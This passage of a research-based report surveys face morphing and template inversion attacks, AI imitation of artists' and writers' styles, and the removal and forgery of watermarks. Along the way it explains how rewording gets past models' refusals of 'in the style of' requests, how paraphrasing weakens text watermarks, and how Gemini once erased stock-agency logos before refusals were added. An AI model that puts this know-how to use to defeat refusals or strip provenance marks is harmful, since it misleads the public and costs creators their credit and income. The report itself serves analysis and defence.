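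Even with a 1% false alarm rate, a passport office that receives 10,000 honest applications a day would have to investigate about 100 of them. Ngan and Grother (2025) acknowledge in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that nobody knows how many morphs these investigations would catch. The known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work. Ngan and Grother think one of the best defences is to have a trusted attendant take the photographs instead of accepting ones that applicants supply.

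### Faces rebuilt from stolen templates

Template inversion rebuilds a picture of a face from the list of numbers in its template. Mai and colleagues assumed that an attacker had stolen a template and could run the program that made it, without seeing how it worked. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the rebuilt face matched the original photograph 95% of the time and a different photograph of the same person 58% of the time. On a second collection of photographs, the figures were 74% and 38%.

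The second test is more worrying, because a rebuilt face that matches other photographs of the victim may also give access to the victim's accounts elsewhere. However, Mai and colleagues fed the images directly into the recognition software, whereas an attacker at a real camera would also have to get past any check for a live person.

Results since then are stronger, at least when the attacker knows which program produced the template. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods under that condition. All five matched the original photograph about 99% of the time or more, and other photographs of the person between 57% and 98% of the time.

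Until recently, an attacker needed to know the program to succeed. On six unfamiliar programs, the four earlier methods matched the original photograph at about the rate expected by chance. Shen and colleagues' method matched it 25% to 37% of the time, and matched other photographs of the person 15% to 17% of the time. Keeping the choice of software secret still helps, but less than it did.

### Protecting templates

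People whose face templates leak can't change their faces as they would a password, and the same face may also unlock a phone and an office door. Well-designed websites store each password only as a hash, a scrambled version that is useless for logging in, and hash each login attempt to check for a match. Hashing doesn't work for biometrics because no two photographs give identical templates, and even a tiny change in the input produces a completely different hash. Ordinary encryption has a related weakness, because the system must decrypt the template before comparing it. Mai and colleagues wrote in 2017 that almost all face recognition vendors stored templates without special protection, though some kept them in secure hardware, as Apple did on the iPhone X.

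Anyone can find photographs of most people online, especially celebrities, but a leaked database also ties each face to an account and includes people who have kept their pictures private. Fingerprints are much harder to collect from the internet than faces.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets out what template protection should achieve. Nobody who obtains a stored template should be able to recover the face or fingerprint from it. Nobody should be able to tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person. The operator should be able to cancel a template and issue a new one from the same face. One approach, called cancellable biometrics, distorts each template using a secret value and compares only the distorted versions, so the operator can respond to a leak by changing the secret.

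The distortion has to hide the face while keeping two pictures of the same person close together, which is difficult. Suppose it lowered honest customers' scores by 0.13 in the system that Mai and colleagues tested and left strangers' scores unchanged. To keep admitting the same customers, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 0.51 to 0.38, which would raise the false match rate from 0.1% to 1%. Mai and colleagues judged the real trade-off between accuracy and security so severe that the best schemes were "still far from practical". Newer schemes may do better, but they still have to trade accuracy against security.

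### Photographs of people who do not exist

A synthetic identity photo gives a face to an invented customer. It only has to look like an ordinary portrait and match any other pictures the applicant supplies, whereas the three other kinds of image have to match a real person. If the same invented face appears on an identity document and in a selfie, comparing the two will confirm that they match. Searching a database of past applicants will not expose the fraud either, because nobody with that face has applied before.

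Few published measurements of this harm exist. There seems to be no equivalent of NIST's morph evaluation showing how often such photographs pass identity checks. Whether one passes probably depends less on the portrait than on the other checks, such as whether the document is genuine and whether a live person is in front of the camera.

### How much general-purpose models matter

Most of the research in this area uses specialised software. The master faces came from a network that generates only faces, controlled by a search program written for the purpose. For morphs, a face generator is not the strongest tool. Ferrara and Franco reproduce figures from the developers of one method, in which both contributors matched 65% of the morphs from a standard face generator, 93% to 94% of those from a version adapted for morphing, and 100% of those made with conventional image processing. *Vulnerability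 Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* had also found that simple morphs from a face generator posed no significant threat. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the conventional technique as a strong, low-cost attack.

Some methods for rebuilding faces from biometric templates use general-purpose models as components. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) improves the rebuilt faces with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and Shen and colleagues list another inversion method that builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both models are open-weight, and in these systems they receive templates or numbers derived from them, so there is no written request for a model to refuse. Researchers have also tried using chatbots for defense, by asking ChatGPT and similar models to spot morphed faces.

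None of this work measures what someone could do with only a commercial chatbot or image generator, so the evidence is limited. It suggests that stricter refusal training for those products would have little effect on many-person samples, morphs or template inversion. Synthetic identity photos are probably the exception, because ordinary image generators can already produce a convincing portrait, but a request for a plain portrait gives little reason to refuse.

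## Imitation of an artist's or writer's style

A style usually becomes clear only over several works, so *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) defines an artist's style as a set of elements that appear often across a body of work. For example, a painter might favour certain colours and hard outlines, or a writer short sentences and semicolons.

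Imitating a style differs from copying expression, because a model can write a new paragraph in a novelist's style without reproducing any particular passage. Style is also separate from subject matter, since a car park painted in Van Gogh's style would still look like his work. A signature is different again, because it identifies who made a picture regardless of how the picture looks. These categories can overlap. If a reviewer ends every review with the same sentence, that sentence is both a piece of expression and part of the reviewer's style.

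### How models imitate a style

The easiest way to imitate a style is to name the artist or writer in the request. This works only if the training data included enough of that person's work labelled with their name, which is more likely for famous people. For anyone else, a user can put samples of the person's work in the prompt and ask for something similar.

Someone can fine-tune a model to imitate an artist or writer by continuing its training on that person's collected work, which changes the model's parameters. The makers of Glaze, a tool that helps artists resist imitation, say home users do this with open-weight image models and get a version that can draw anything in the artist's style.

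In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a language model on the books of individual novelists. They split each author's books into short excerpts, paired every excerpt with a description of its events, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from the description. The model learns the author's style because it stays much the same across excerpts while the events change.

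### Measuring resemblance

Software can compare styles in much the same way as it compares faces. A neural network turns each work into a list of numbers, and its training places works by the same person close together. If u and v are the lists for two works, a common measure of how far apart they are is the cosine distance,

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

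In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built lists of numbers that reflect an image's colours, textures and shapes, and used them to score generated images against an artist's real work. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements* instead treats the problem as classification, with software identifying the artist from a whole set of images. By that method, image generators potentially copied the styles of 20.2% of 372 prolific artists.

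*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six programs that measure the distance between texts, using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. With the best program, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two reviews by different people. A cut-off of 0.265 separated the two groups best. Given one pair of each kind, the program would rate the same-author pair as closer about 96% of the time.

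That is accurate enough for comparing models, but a small distance doesn't prove that a model has learned a style. Two texts can also be close because they cover the same topic or share whole sentences, and both occur in the impersonation experiments.

### Competing with the person imitated

Imitating someone's style can cause two separate harms. One is substitution, in which the imitation can compete with the person imitated even if everyone knows who or what made it. For example, a novel sold openly as "in the manner of" a living author can substitute for her books. The other is impersonation, in which a text passes as the work of someone who did not write it, and the harm depends on that mistake. A forged email to the author's bank in her name impersonates her without competing with anything she sells.

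The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on substitution. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

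Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was closer to the author's style or better written. The judges were 516 college-educated general readers and the trained writers, who never judged their own work. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
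|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than probabilities. If p is the chance that a reader picks the AI passage, the odds ratio is the odds of picking it, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds of picking the human one, (1 − p)/p, which equals (p/(1 − p))². Their ratio of 8.16 for trained writers judging style therefore corresponds to p = 0.74. The table's figures for prompted models come from applying the same calculation to the published ratios.

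The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the authors' originals, so copying does not seem to explain the result. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that trained readers dislike in AI prose. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so a bookshop that relied on it to label AI books would miss most such imitations.

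Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with the $25,000 that the writers in the study would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a coherent novel.

The study shows that a fine-tuned model can beat trained human imitators over a page or two, but it did not test whether readers would choose the imitation over the author's own next book. The general readers agreed with each other only slightly, which suggests that their preferences were weak or varied a lot. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, a much narrower margin than in the study.

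### Passing as someone else

Impersonation by style is older than AI. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists later saw that he used them in a different grammatical way.

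Language models seem to make similar mistakes when they have only a few samples to work from. Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave six recent models three reviews at a time, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews. An imitation counted as a success if it fell within the 0.265 cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

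Much of even Gemini's figure comes from copied sentences. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. With the other, which included a firm instruction not to copy, they contained 690. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches between two sets of real reviews by the same people. They used models available in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

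Zeng and Nini asked GPT-4o, an older model, to rewrite texts in the style of particular people, using their emails, text messages or tweets as samples. Six methods of authorship verification, which judge whether a given person wrote a text, rejected most of the results. Elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people repeat their favourite words and phrases, while models vary theirs more. The methods may therefore be detecting signs of machine writing as well as differences from the supposed author's style.

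In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary authors. They gave the models five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to write. Verification software accepted about 96% of the imitated emails as the person's own, but only 17% to 21% of the blog posts. However, it also accepted about 85% of emails from models given only the summary. Most of the apparent success with emails therefore came from their content or the conventions of office email rather than from personal style.

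However, Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled verification software up to 78% of the time. Fine-tuning might also do better, since it worked well for novelists. A leaked email archive may contain enough of a person's writing for fine-tuning, but none of the three studies of ordinary writers tested this.

These results should reassure a court with a forensic linguist more than an employee who gets a message supposedly from a manager. The employee doesn't run verification software, and Gupta and Ishihara cite research in which human readers failed to notice imitations. As with cloned voices, how well software detects imitations is weak evidence of whether people will believe them.

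### Whether imitation is a harm at all

Few people would defend impersonation, so the dispute is mostly about substitution. Artists learn by imitating each other, and genres exist because writers borrow. If imitation alone wronged the person imitated, much of art history would be wrongful. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept part of this argument, pointing out that a thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland compete with her but do not infringe her copyright.

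One reply is that AI can imitate a style faster and on a larger scale than people can. A human imitator needs years to master another painter's manner and can then produce only so many pictures, while a fine-tuned model can produce them as fast as people request them. The harm therefore depends partly on quantity. An illustrator might lose one commission to a single imitation, but thousands of imitations could make her own work hard to find. This is a difference of degree, though, and the argument would apply equally to large numbers of AI pictures in no particular style.

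The other reply is that the imitating model was trained on the artist's own work without permission. Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that training involves making copies, which human reading does not. This gives the artist a more specific complaint, because the copied work helped to build a competitor. But the complaint is about training, so a developer could resolve it completely by paying for a licence, even if the imitations then took just as many commissions.

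Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze project at the University of Chicago, told Communications of the ACM that the artists he met in 2022 described "a loss of identity" as well as of income. His team also reports that poor imitations, often with the artist's name still attached to the file, damage artists' reputations, and that enrolment at art schools has fallen. These reports come from conversations with artists and teachers, so they are weak evidence of how large the effects are.

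Writers' reactions suggest that the value of a style may not lie only in the finished text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that many of the writers who learned they had preferred AI passages began to value writing for its process and intention. If book buyers feel the same way, a label reading "written by AI" could protect authors fairly well. Chakrabarty and colleagues couldn't test this because their readers chose without knowing which passages were AI-written, and they warn that a low price might win customers over anyway.

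### Copyright and style in the courts

Copyright in the United States protects an author's expression but not a style. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, by contrast, protects a person's voice even against simulation. Because style is unprotected, an artist who objects to imitation usually has to challenge the model's training instead. The developer usually answers that the training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors, including the effect on the market for the copied work.

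The main legal theory connecting imitation of style to copyright is market dilution. Under this theory, copying books to train a model can fail the fair use test if the model's outputs crowd those books out of the market, even when no output copies any of them. The US Copyright Office has supported the theory while calling it "uncharted territory".

Two federal judges in California took opposite views of the theory in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup rejected it, comparing the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the theory but still ruled for Meta. In his view, future plaintiffs would have to show that the model can produce competing books, that those books compete in the plaintiffs' own markets, how many sales they displace, and how much the damage depends on the copying. The last point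 is probably the hardest to prove against a general model, which would write almost as well without any one author's books. It is much easier to prove against a model fine-tuned on a single author. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such fine-tuning should not be fair use when the purpose is imitation.

Chhabria also thought that famous authors had less to fear than newcomers, because their fans want books they wrote themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues believe their results suggest otherwise. But Chhabria could still be right, because the readers in their study never compared an imitation with a new book by the author it imitated.

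The leading case on images is still undecided. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts that the illustrator Karla Ortiz and two other artists filed it as a class action in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing is set for 29 September 2027.

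Companies have begun to defend themselves by distinguishing style from expression. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. In October 2026 the three companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

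Film studios have a stronger case because it concerns recognisable characters, which copyright can protect. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were still fighting Midjourney's attempt to narrow their suit, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports.

### Refusing requests that name an artist

Some developers train or program their models to refuse requests for work "in the style of" particular artists. This rule is easy to apply, stops the most casual imitation, and partly addresses the complaints of artists whose names have become search terms for copies of their work.

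The rule is weak because it depends on the artist's name, while the value of the output lies in its form. A request can describe a palette, a rhythm or a way of drawing faces without naming anyone. Such a description is unobjectionable, and a student who has never heard of the artist might use the same words. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that rewording can defeat these refusals, and that training a model not to imitate may not generalize to every form of imitation. A developer could try to block descriptions as well, but a description specific enough to capture one illustrator's style probably also fits several others'.

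Names matter even less when the user supplies samples. Wang and colleagues gave the models they tested only samples of a person's writing and a summary, without describing the style. A list of protected names can cover famous painters, but it can't include every manager whose emails someone might want to forge.

The rule also blocks some harmless requests. A novelist may want help drafting in her own style, and a critic may want a parody. The model usually can't verify who is asking.

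Developers can instead try to remove a style from the model itself. David Bau's group at Northeastern University made a version of an image model that behaves almost exactly like the original, except that it does not imitate Van Gogh. Another of the group's methods redirects the words "Van Gogh" to a more generic style. This again may not work when a prompt doesn't include the name. A user could also fine-tune an open-weight model to restore the style.

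### Protective perturbations

Artists can add a protective perturbation to each picture they publish, before anyone trains on it. The best-known tool for this is Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) introduced after Ortiz told the Chicago team that she would use such a tool.

Glaze makes changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. It chooses them so that the part of an image model that registers style responds almost as it would to a version of the picture in a very different style. A charcoal portrait that looks the same to a person may then resemble an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock to the model, so a model fine-tuned on the altered portraits learns the wrong style.

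People downloaded Glaze 1.6 million times in its first few months. Its makers say it gives little protection to styles that image models already imitate well, such as impressionism, and that the changes it makes to images are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. They also warn that a future method could remove the protection from pictures already online.

Methods for removing protection have since improved. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that a system called LightShed could detect with 99.98% accuracy whether a picture was protected by Nightshade, a related tool from the Chicago team, and could then remove the protection. LightShed's developers presented the work as a call for better defences.

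*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing protection from images often doesn't require specialised software. Ordinary image models undid much of the protection in six schemes, including watermarks and defences against face manipulation. To test the protection of artistic style, the researchers applied Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, to 19 pictures by Van Gogh. When they fine-tuned a generator on the protected pictures, a classifier listed Van Gogh among its three best guesses for 1.3% of the generated images. The figure was 74.6% when an ordinary image model processed the pictures first, compared with 48.2% for an earlier specialised method.

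The test was small, and Van Gogh ranked first for only 4.1% of the images even after the processing. He is also an awkward test case because image generators can already imitate his style, and the results might differ for a little-known illustrator. The study did not test Glaze on artwork. But Pleimling and colleagues tried to strengthen two of the other schemes against their own method and largely failed, and they found that more capable image models were generally better at removing protection. They informed the makers of the affected tools before publishing.

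Glaze's makers have not answered that study directly, but they replied in 2024 when other researchers reported a similar finding, a way to weaken Glaze and Mist. They acknowledged that the method worked to some extent and released a stronger version. They also argued that removing the protection destroys some of the detail an imitator wants, especially in textured work. More broadly, they said that security is a continuing contest, and that spam filters and virus scanners are useful even though somebody eventually gets past each version.

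Glaze is only partly like a spam filter. Both can be updated to deal with new threats, but neither the artist nor the toolmaker can update a picture that somebody has already downloaded. Protection can still make imitation harder in the meantime, which matters to an artist whose imitators are mostly hobbyists. The illustrator Eva Toorenent told Communications of the ACM that she uses Glaze and Nightshade on every new work because they give her a sense of security today, but that she expects the real remedy to come from laws and regulations.

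## Removing and forging marks of origin

A hidden watermark, like a protective perturbation, is a change that people don't notice, but it is meant to record where a work came from. Removing a watermark is the purest case of using an output as raw material, because the picture or text looks the same and only the evidence of its origin has changed. A content filter that accepts the marked version can therefore be expected to accept the unmarked one.

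### Logos, hidden watermarks and signed metadata

A visible ownership mark, such as a photo agency's logo across a preview image, shows who owns the picture and makes an unpaid copy unpleasant to use. A hidden watermark is a pattern that only software can find in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. AI providers use hidden watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, to show that a model produced or altered something.

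Signed metadata is a note attached to a file and signed with the issuer's private cryptographic key, so anyone can check who issued the note and whether it has been altered. The usual format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use it too.

A signature makes a metadata note about a file's origin very hard to forge, but the note is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that re-saving a file, converting it or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. A hidden watermark can survive all three because it is part of the content, but it is tied to that content less firmly than a signed note is, so somebody may be able to copy it onto other material.

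Removal takes away true information about a work's origin, and forgery adds false information. They harm different people:

| Mark | Harmed by removal | Harmed by forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Visible ownership mark | The owner, who loses a sale or a credit | The real owner, and buyers who pay the wrong person |
| Hidden AI watermark | People who take synthetic material for genuine | People whose genuine work looks synthetic, and the AI provider that gets the blame |
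| Signed metadata | People who need the file's history | Anyone who trusts the signature, if the key has leaked |

Forging an AI watermark could be worse than removing one. Most material online has no mark, so a synthetic picture without one doesn't stand out. But if someone adds an AI watermark to a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe, the politician can point to apparently technical proof that the recording is fake. Such forgery becomes more useful as people learn to trust the marks.

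A genuine mark can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up, translate or format their own writing could end up with an AI mark on it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that light proofreading will often leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. But a translation does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. If a novelist used Claude to translate her own book, the translation would test positive, and readers might wrongly conclude that AI wrote the book.

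### How a text watermark works

The best-known statistical method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and chooses each from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The watermark works as follows:

1. Before each choice, a key and the preceding token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ.
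2. The program raises the scores of all the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. A detector with the same key later reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in the text. It does not need the model.
4. The detector compares the count with what chance would produce.

The effect depends on how predictable the next word is. In one of their main tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the green scores by 2 units. If the model gave two words a 50% probability each and only one was green, it would choose the green one 88% of the time. But if it gave "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", it would still write "Obama" more than 99% of the time with that word on the red list. The watermark is therefore strong in loose prose but weak in code, formulas and quotations.

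For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top line is how many more green tokens the text has than an unmarked text would have on average. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance.

A 200-token text with γ = 0.5 should contain about 100 green tokens if it has no watermark, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed, so the detector reports a watermark. If somebody then rewords the text and the count falls to 108, z drops to about 1.1. Roughly one unmarked text in seven would contain at least that many green tokens by chance, so the count is no longer useful evidence of a watermark, although the text's meaning has not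 changed.

With this threshold and 200-token texts, the detector found 98.4% of the watermarked outputs. Most of those it missed were predictable passages, typically text the model had memorised.

At the same threshold, a service that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score can give more false alarms than the formula implies, so the real number could be higher. One cause is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

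Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It uses a key to make choices that the model would otherwise make at random, such as between "overcast" and "grey", instead of favouring a list of words. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match it.

Google tested its method for marking AI text on some of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Some critics still argue that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replies that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words.

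### How well marks survive

Regenerating a work tends to weaken its mark, because the new version keeps what people would notice but replaces much of the fine detail or wording that carried the mark. Ordinary editing usually weakens the mark less, but results vary between methods.

For images, Google DeepMind's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), reports better detection and robustness than earlier methods across a wide range of changes to the picture. Some other methods are fragile. Pleimling and colleagues found that one recent method, VINE, held up fairly well against general image models, but a crop of only 0.7% destroyed its mark. People crop pictures all the time, so a mark like this would often be removed by accident.

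Deliberate attacks remove watermarks more effectively. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one attack on nine image watermarks that store a short string of ones and zeros. Afterwards, the detectors read about 53% of the digits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the pictures showed no visible damage. The attack worked without knowledge of the watermarking method or access to the detector. It also defeated SynthID on all 20 pictures tested. That sample is small, but the result would be very unlikely if SynthID usually survived the attack.

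Google's results are compatible with this one, since a watermark can withstand compression and resizing but fail against a deliberate attempt to remove it. Removal may leave traces, though. Cao and colleagues also built a detector, which they describe as promising, for pictures that had been through their attack. An investigator could use it to learn that somebody had tampered with a picture, but probably not what the original mark contained.

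The evidence on audio covers forgery as well as removal. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) studied AudioSeal, a leading watermark for speech, in *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*. AudioSeal's detector scores each recording from 0 to 1, and its makers treat anything above 0.5 as marked. The detector made no mistakes on 1,600 marked and 1,600 unmarked clips, but a common type of sound processing lowered the average score of the marked clips to 0.47, with little loss of sound quality.

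Removal alone would not have defeated the watermark, because a lower threshold of about 0.15 still separated AI speech from human speech perfectly. But Faziludeen and colleagues also gave genuine human speech high scores, so a threshold low enough to catch weakened marks accepts more forged ones. They conclude that the watermark can't reliably distinguish AI speech from human speech when attackers both remove and forge marks. They tested only AudioSeal, so their data don't fully support their doubts about audio watermarks in general.

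Text watermarks survive copying and pasting, and some editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that someone would have to change about a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove their strictest watermark. Anthropic says light editing probably won't completely remove its watermark, but rewriting every word will. It also says very short passages may never have had a detectable mark. It therefore warns against treating a missing mark as evidence that a person wrote something.

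### Whether a strong watermark is possible

A watermark is strong if nobody can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that an attacker can tell whether an altered output is still good. The second is that small alterations often preserve quality, and that enough of them can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

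The argument relies on the fact that a usable detector rarely flags unmarked work, so for any given key only a tiny share of all possible good answers can count as marked. An attacker who changes a marked answer enough while keeping it good will almost certainly arrive at an unmarked one, even without knowing the key.

The second assumption suits some works better than others. There are many good essays on photosynthesis, and a cheating student would be happy with any of them. But someone who wants a particular news photograph for free has no use for a different one, even if it is just as good. The theorem therefore has little bearing on ownership marks. It is more of a problem for AI watermarks, because a person spreading a fake picture of an explosion rarely cares exactly how the smoke looks.

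Anthropic instead says that a text is arguably no longer AI-generated if every word has been replaced. That seems fair if the student did the rewriting, but it is less convincing if a second AI model did.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* that as AI text becomes more like human writing, any method of detecting it must either miss more AI text or flag more human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that even a slight difference between the two becomes detectable with enough text.

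The reworded example had a green share of 54%, which is too low to detect the watermark in 200 tokens. But if the share stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length and reaches 4 at 2,500 tokens, or several pages. Detection can therefore work on a long report or an account that posts every day, but not on a single short message. It also fails on longer text if the rewording brings the green share back to 50%.

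Weaker watermarks are still useful despite these arguments. Most people who share an AI picture don't try to hide where it came from, and a mark that survives ordinary use will identify many of those pictures.

### Gemini and the stock photographs

In March 2025, users discovered that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, could remove the watermarks from stock agencies' preview pictures. Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* reported that this worked on images from Getty Images, Shutterstock and iStock, which charge for clean copies. Editing software could already erase watermarks, but Gemini was free and unusually good at filling in the picture underneath. It sometimes failed on large or semi-transparent watermarks.

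Sherrer (2025), in *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos*, notes that two competitors to Google's Gemini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not allow watermark removal. Google said that using its tools to infringe copyright broke its terms of service and that it was monitoring the experimental release. On 17 March, a user reported that Gemini now refused such requests. Android Central inferred that Google had intervened, but Google had not confirmed this.

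Gemini removed the logo of the photographer's agency and put a small mark of its own in the corner of each edited picture. The mark associated the photograph with AI, so anyone who saw it would at least know that the picture had been through Google's software.

Google now lets users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, as Bonk (2026) reported on 14 August 2026 in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* adds that the option covers images, videos and songs, except in countries whose laws require a visible mark. Google still adds the SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata, and users can check a picture for them by uploading it to the Gemini app. But without the visible mark, a person who only looks at the picture gets no warning. There seems to be no published test of how Google's current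 models respond to stock agencies' logos.

### American law on ownership marks

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act prohibits intentionally removing "copyright management information", which includes a work's title and the names of its author and owner, without authority. The prohibition applies only if the person knows, or has good reason to know, that the removal will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. This makes it somewhat narrower than Sherrer suggests in describing the removal of a watermark without the owner's permission as illegal in the United States, except in rare cases. The rule would usually cover someone who erases an agency's logo to avoid paying for a picture, but usually not someone who has already licensed the picture.

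The section also prohibits forgery by anyone who knows the information is false and intends to assist or conceal infringement. Owners can claim $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proving how much money they lost.

These rules fit AI providers' watermarks poorly. A SynthID watermark indicates that Google's software was involved, but doesn't identify the picture's owner, and American law gives no copyright to a picture generated without human authorship. Someone who removes the watermark from such a picture may therefore be hiding its origin without helping anyone infringe a copyright. If they then use the picture to deceive people, fraud or other laws may apply.

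### The European duty to mark AI output

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

Systems already on the market had four more months to comply. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), that period ended on 2 December, and noncompliant companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California also introduced transparency rules for AI in early August (Barnes & Thornburg, *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*).

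The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can meet the duty. The code is voluntary, but companies that use another method must show that it is adequate. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories must normally combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark, because neither is enough alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks.

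Under the code, marks should survive cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation, and companies must test them against deliberate removal and copying. The 2025 and 2026 results suggest that many current methods would have difficulty meeting these requirements, although the qualifier "technically feasible" gives companies considerable discretion. Access to detection is also uneven. Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking its file metadata but limits its text watermark detector to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers. The code allows this because text detectors are less reliable and could mislead the public.

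Signatories promise to keep existing metadata in uploaded files as far as they can, and not to offer tools whose purpose is to defeat machine-readable marks. Neither promise would have prevented the Gemini episode, because an agency's logo is visible and a general image editor has many purposes besides removing logos. The promises leave the same gap for the ordinary image models that Pleimling and colleagues used.

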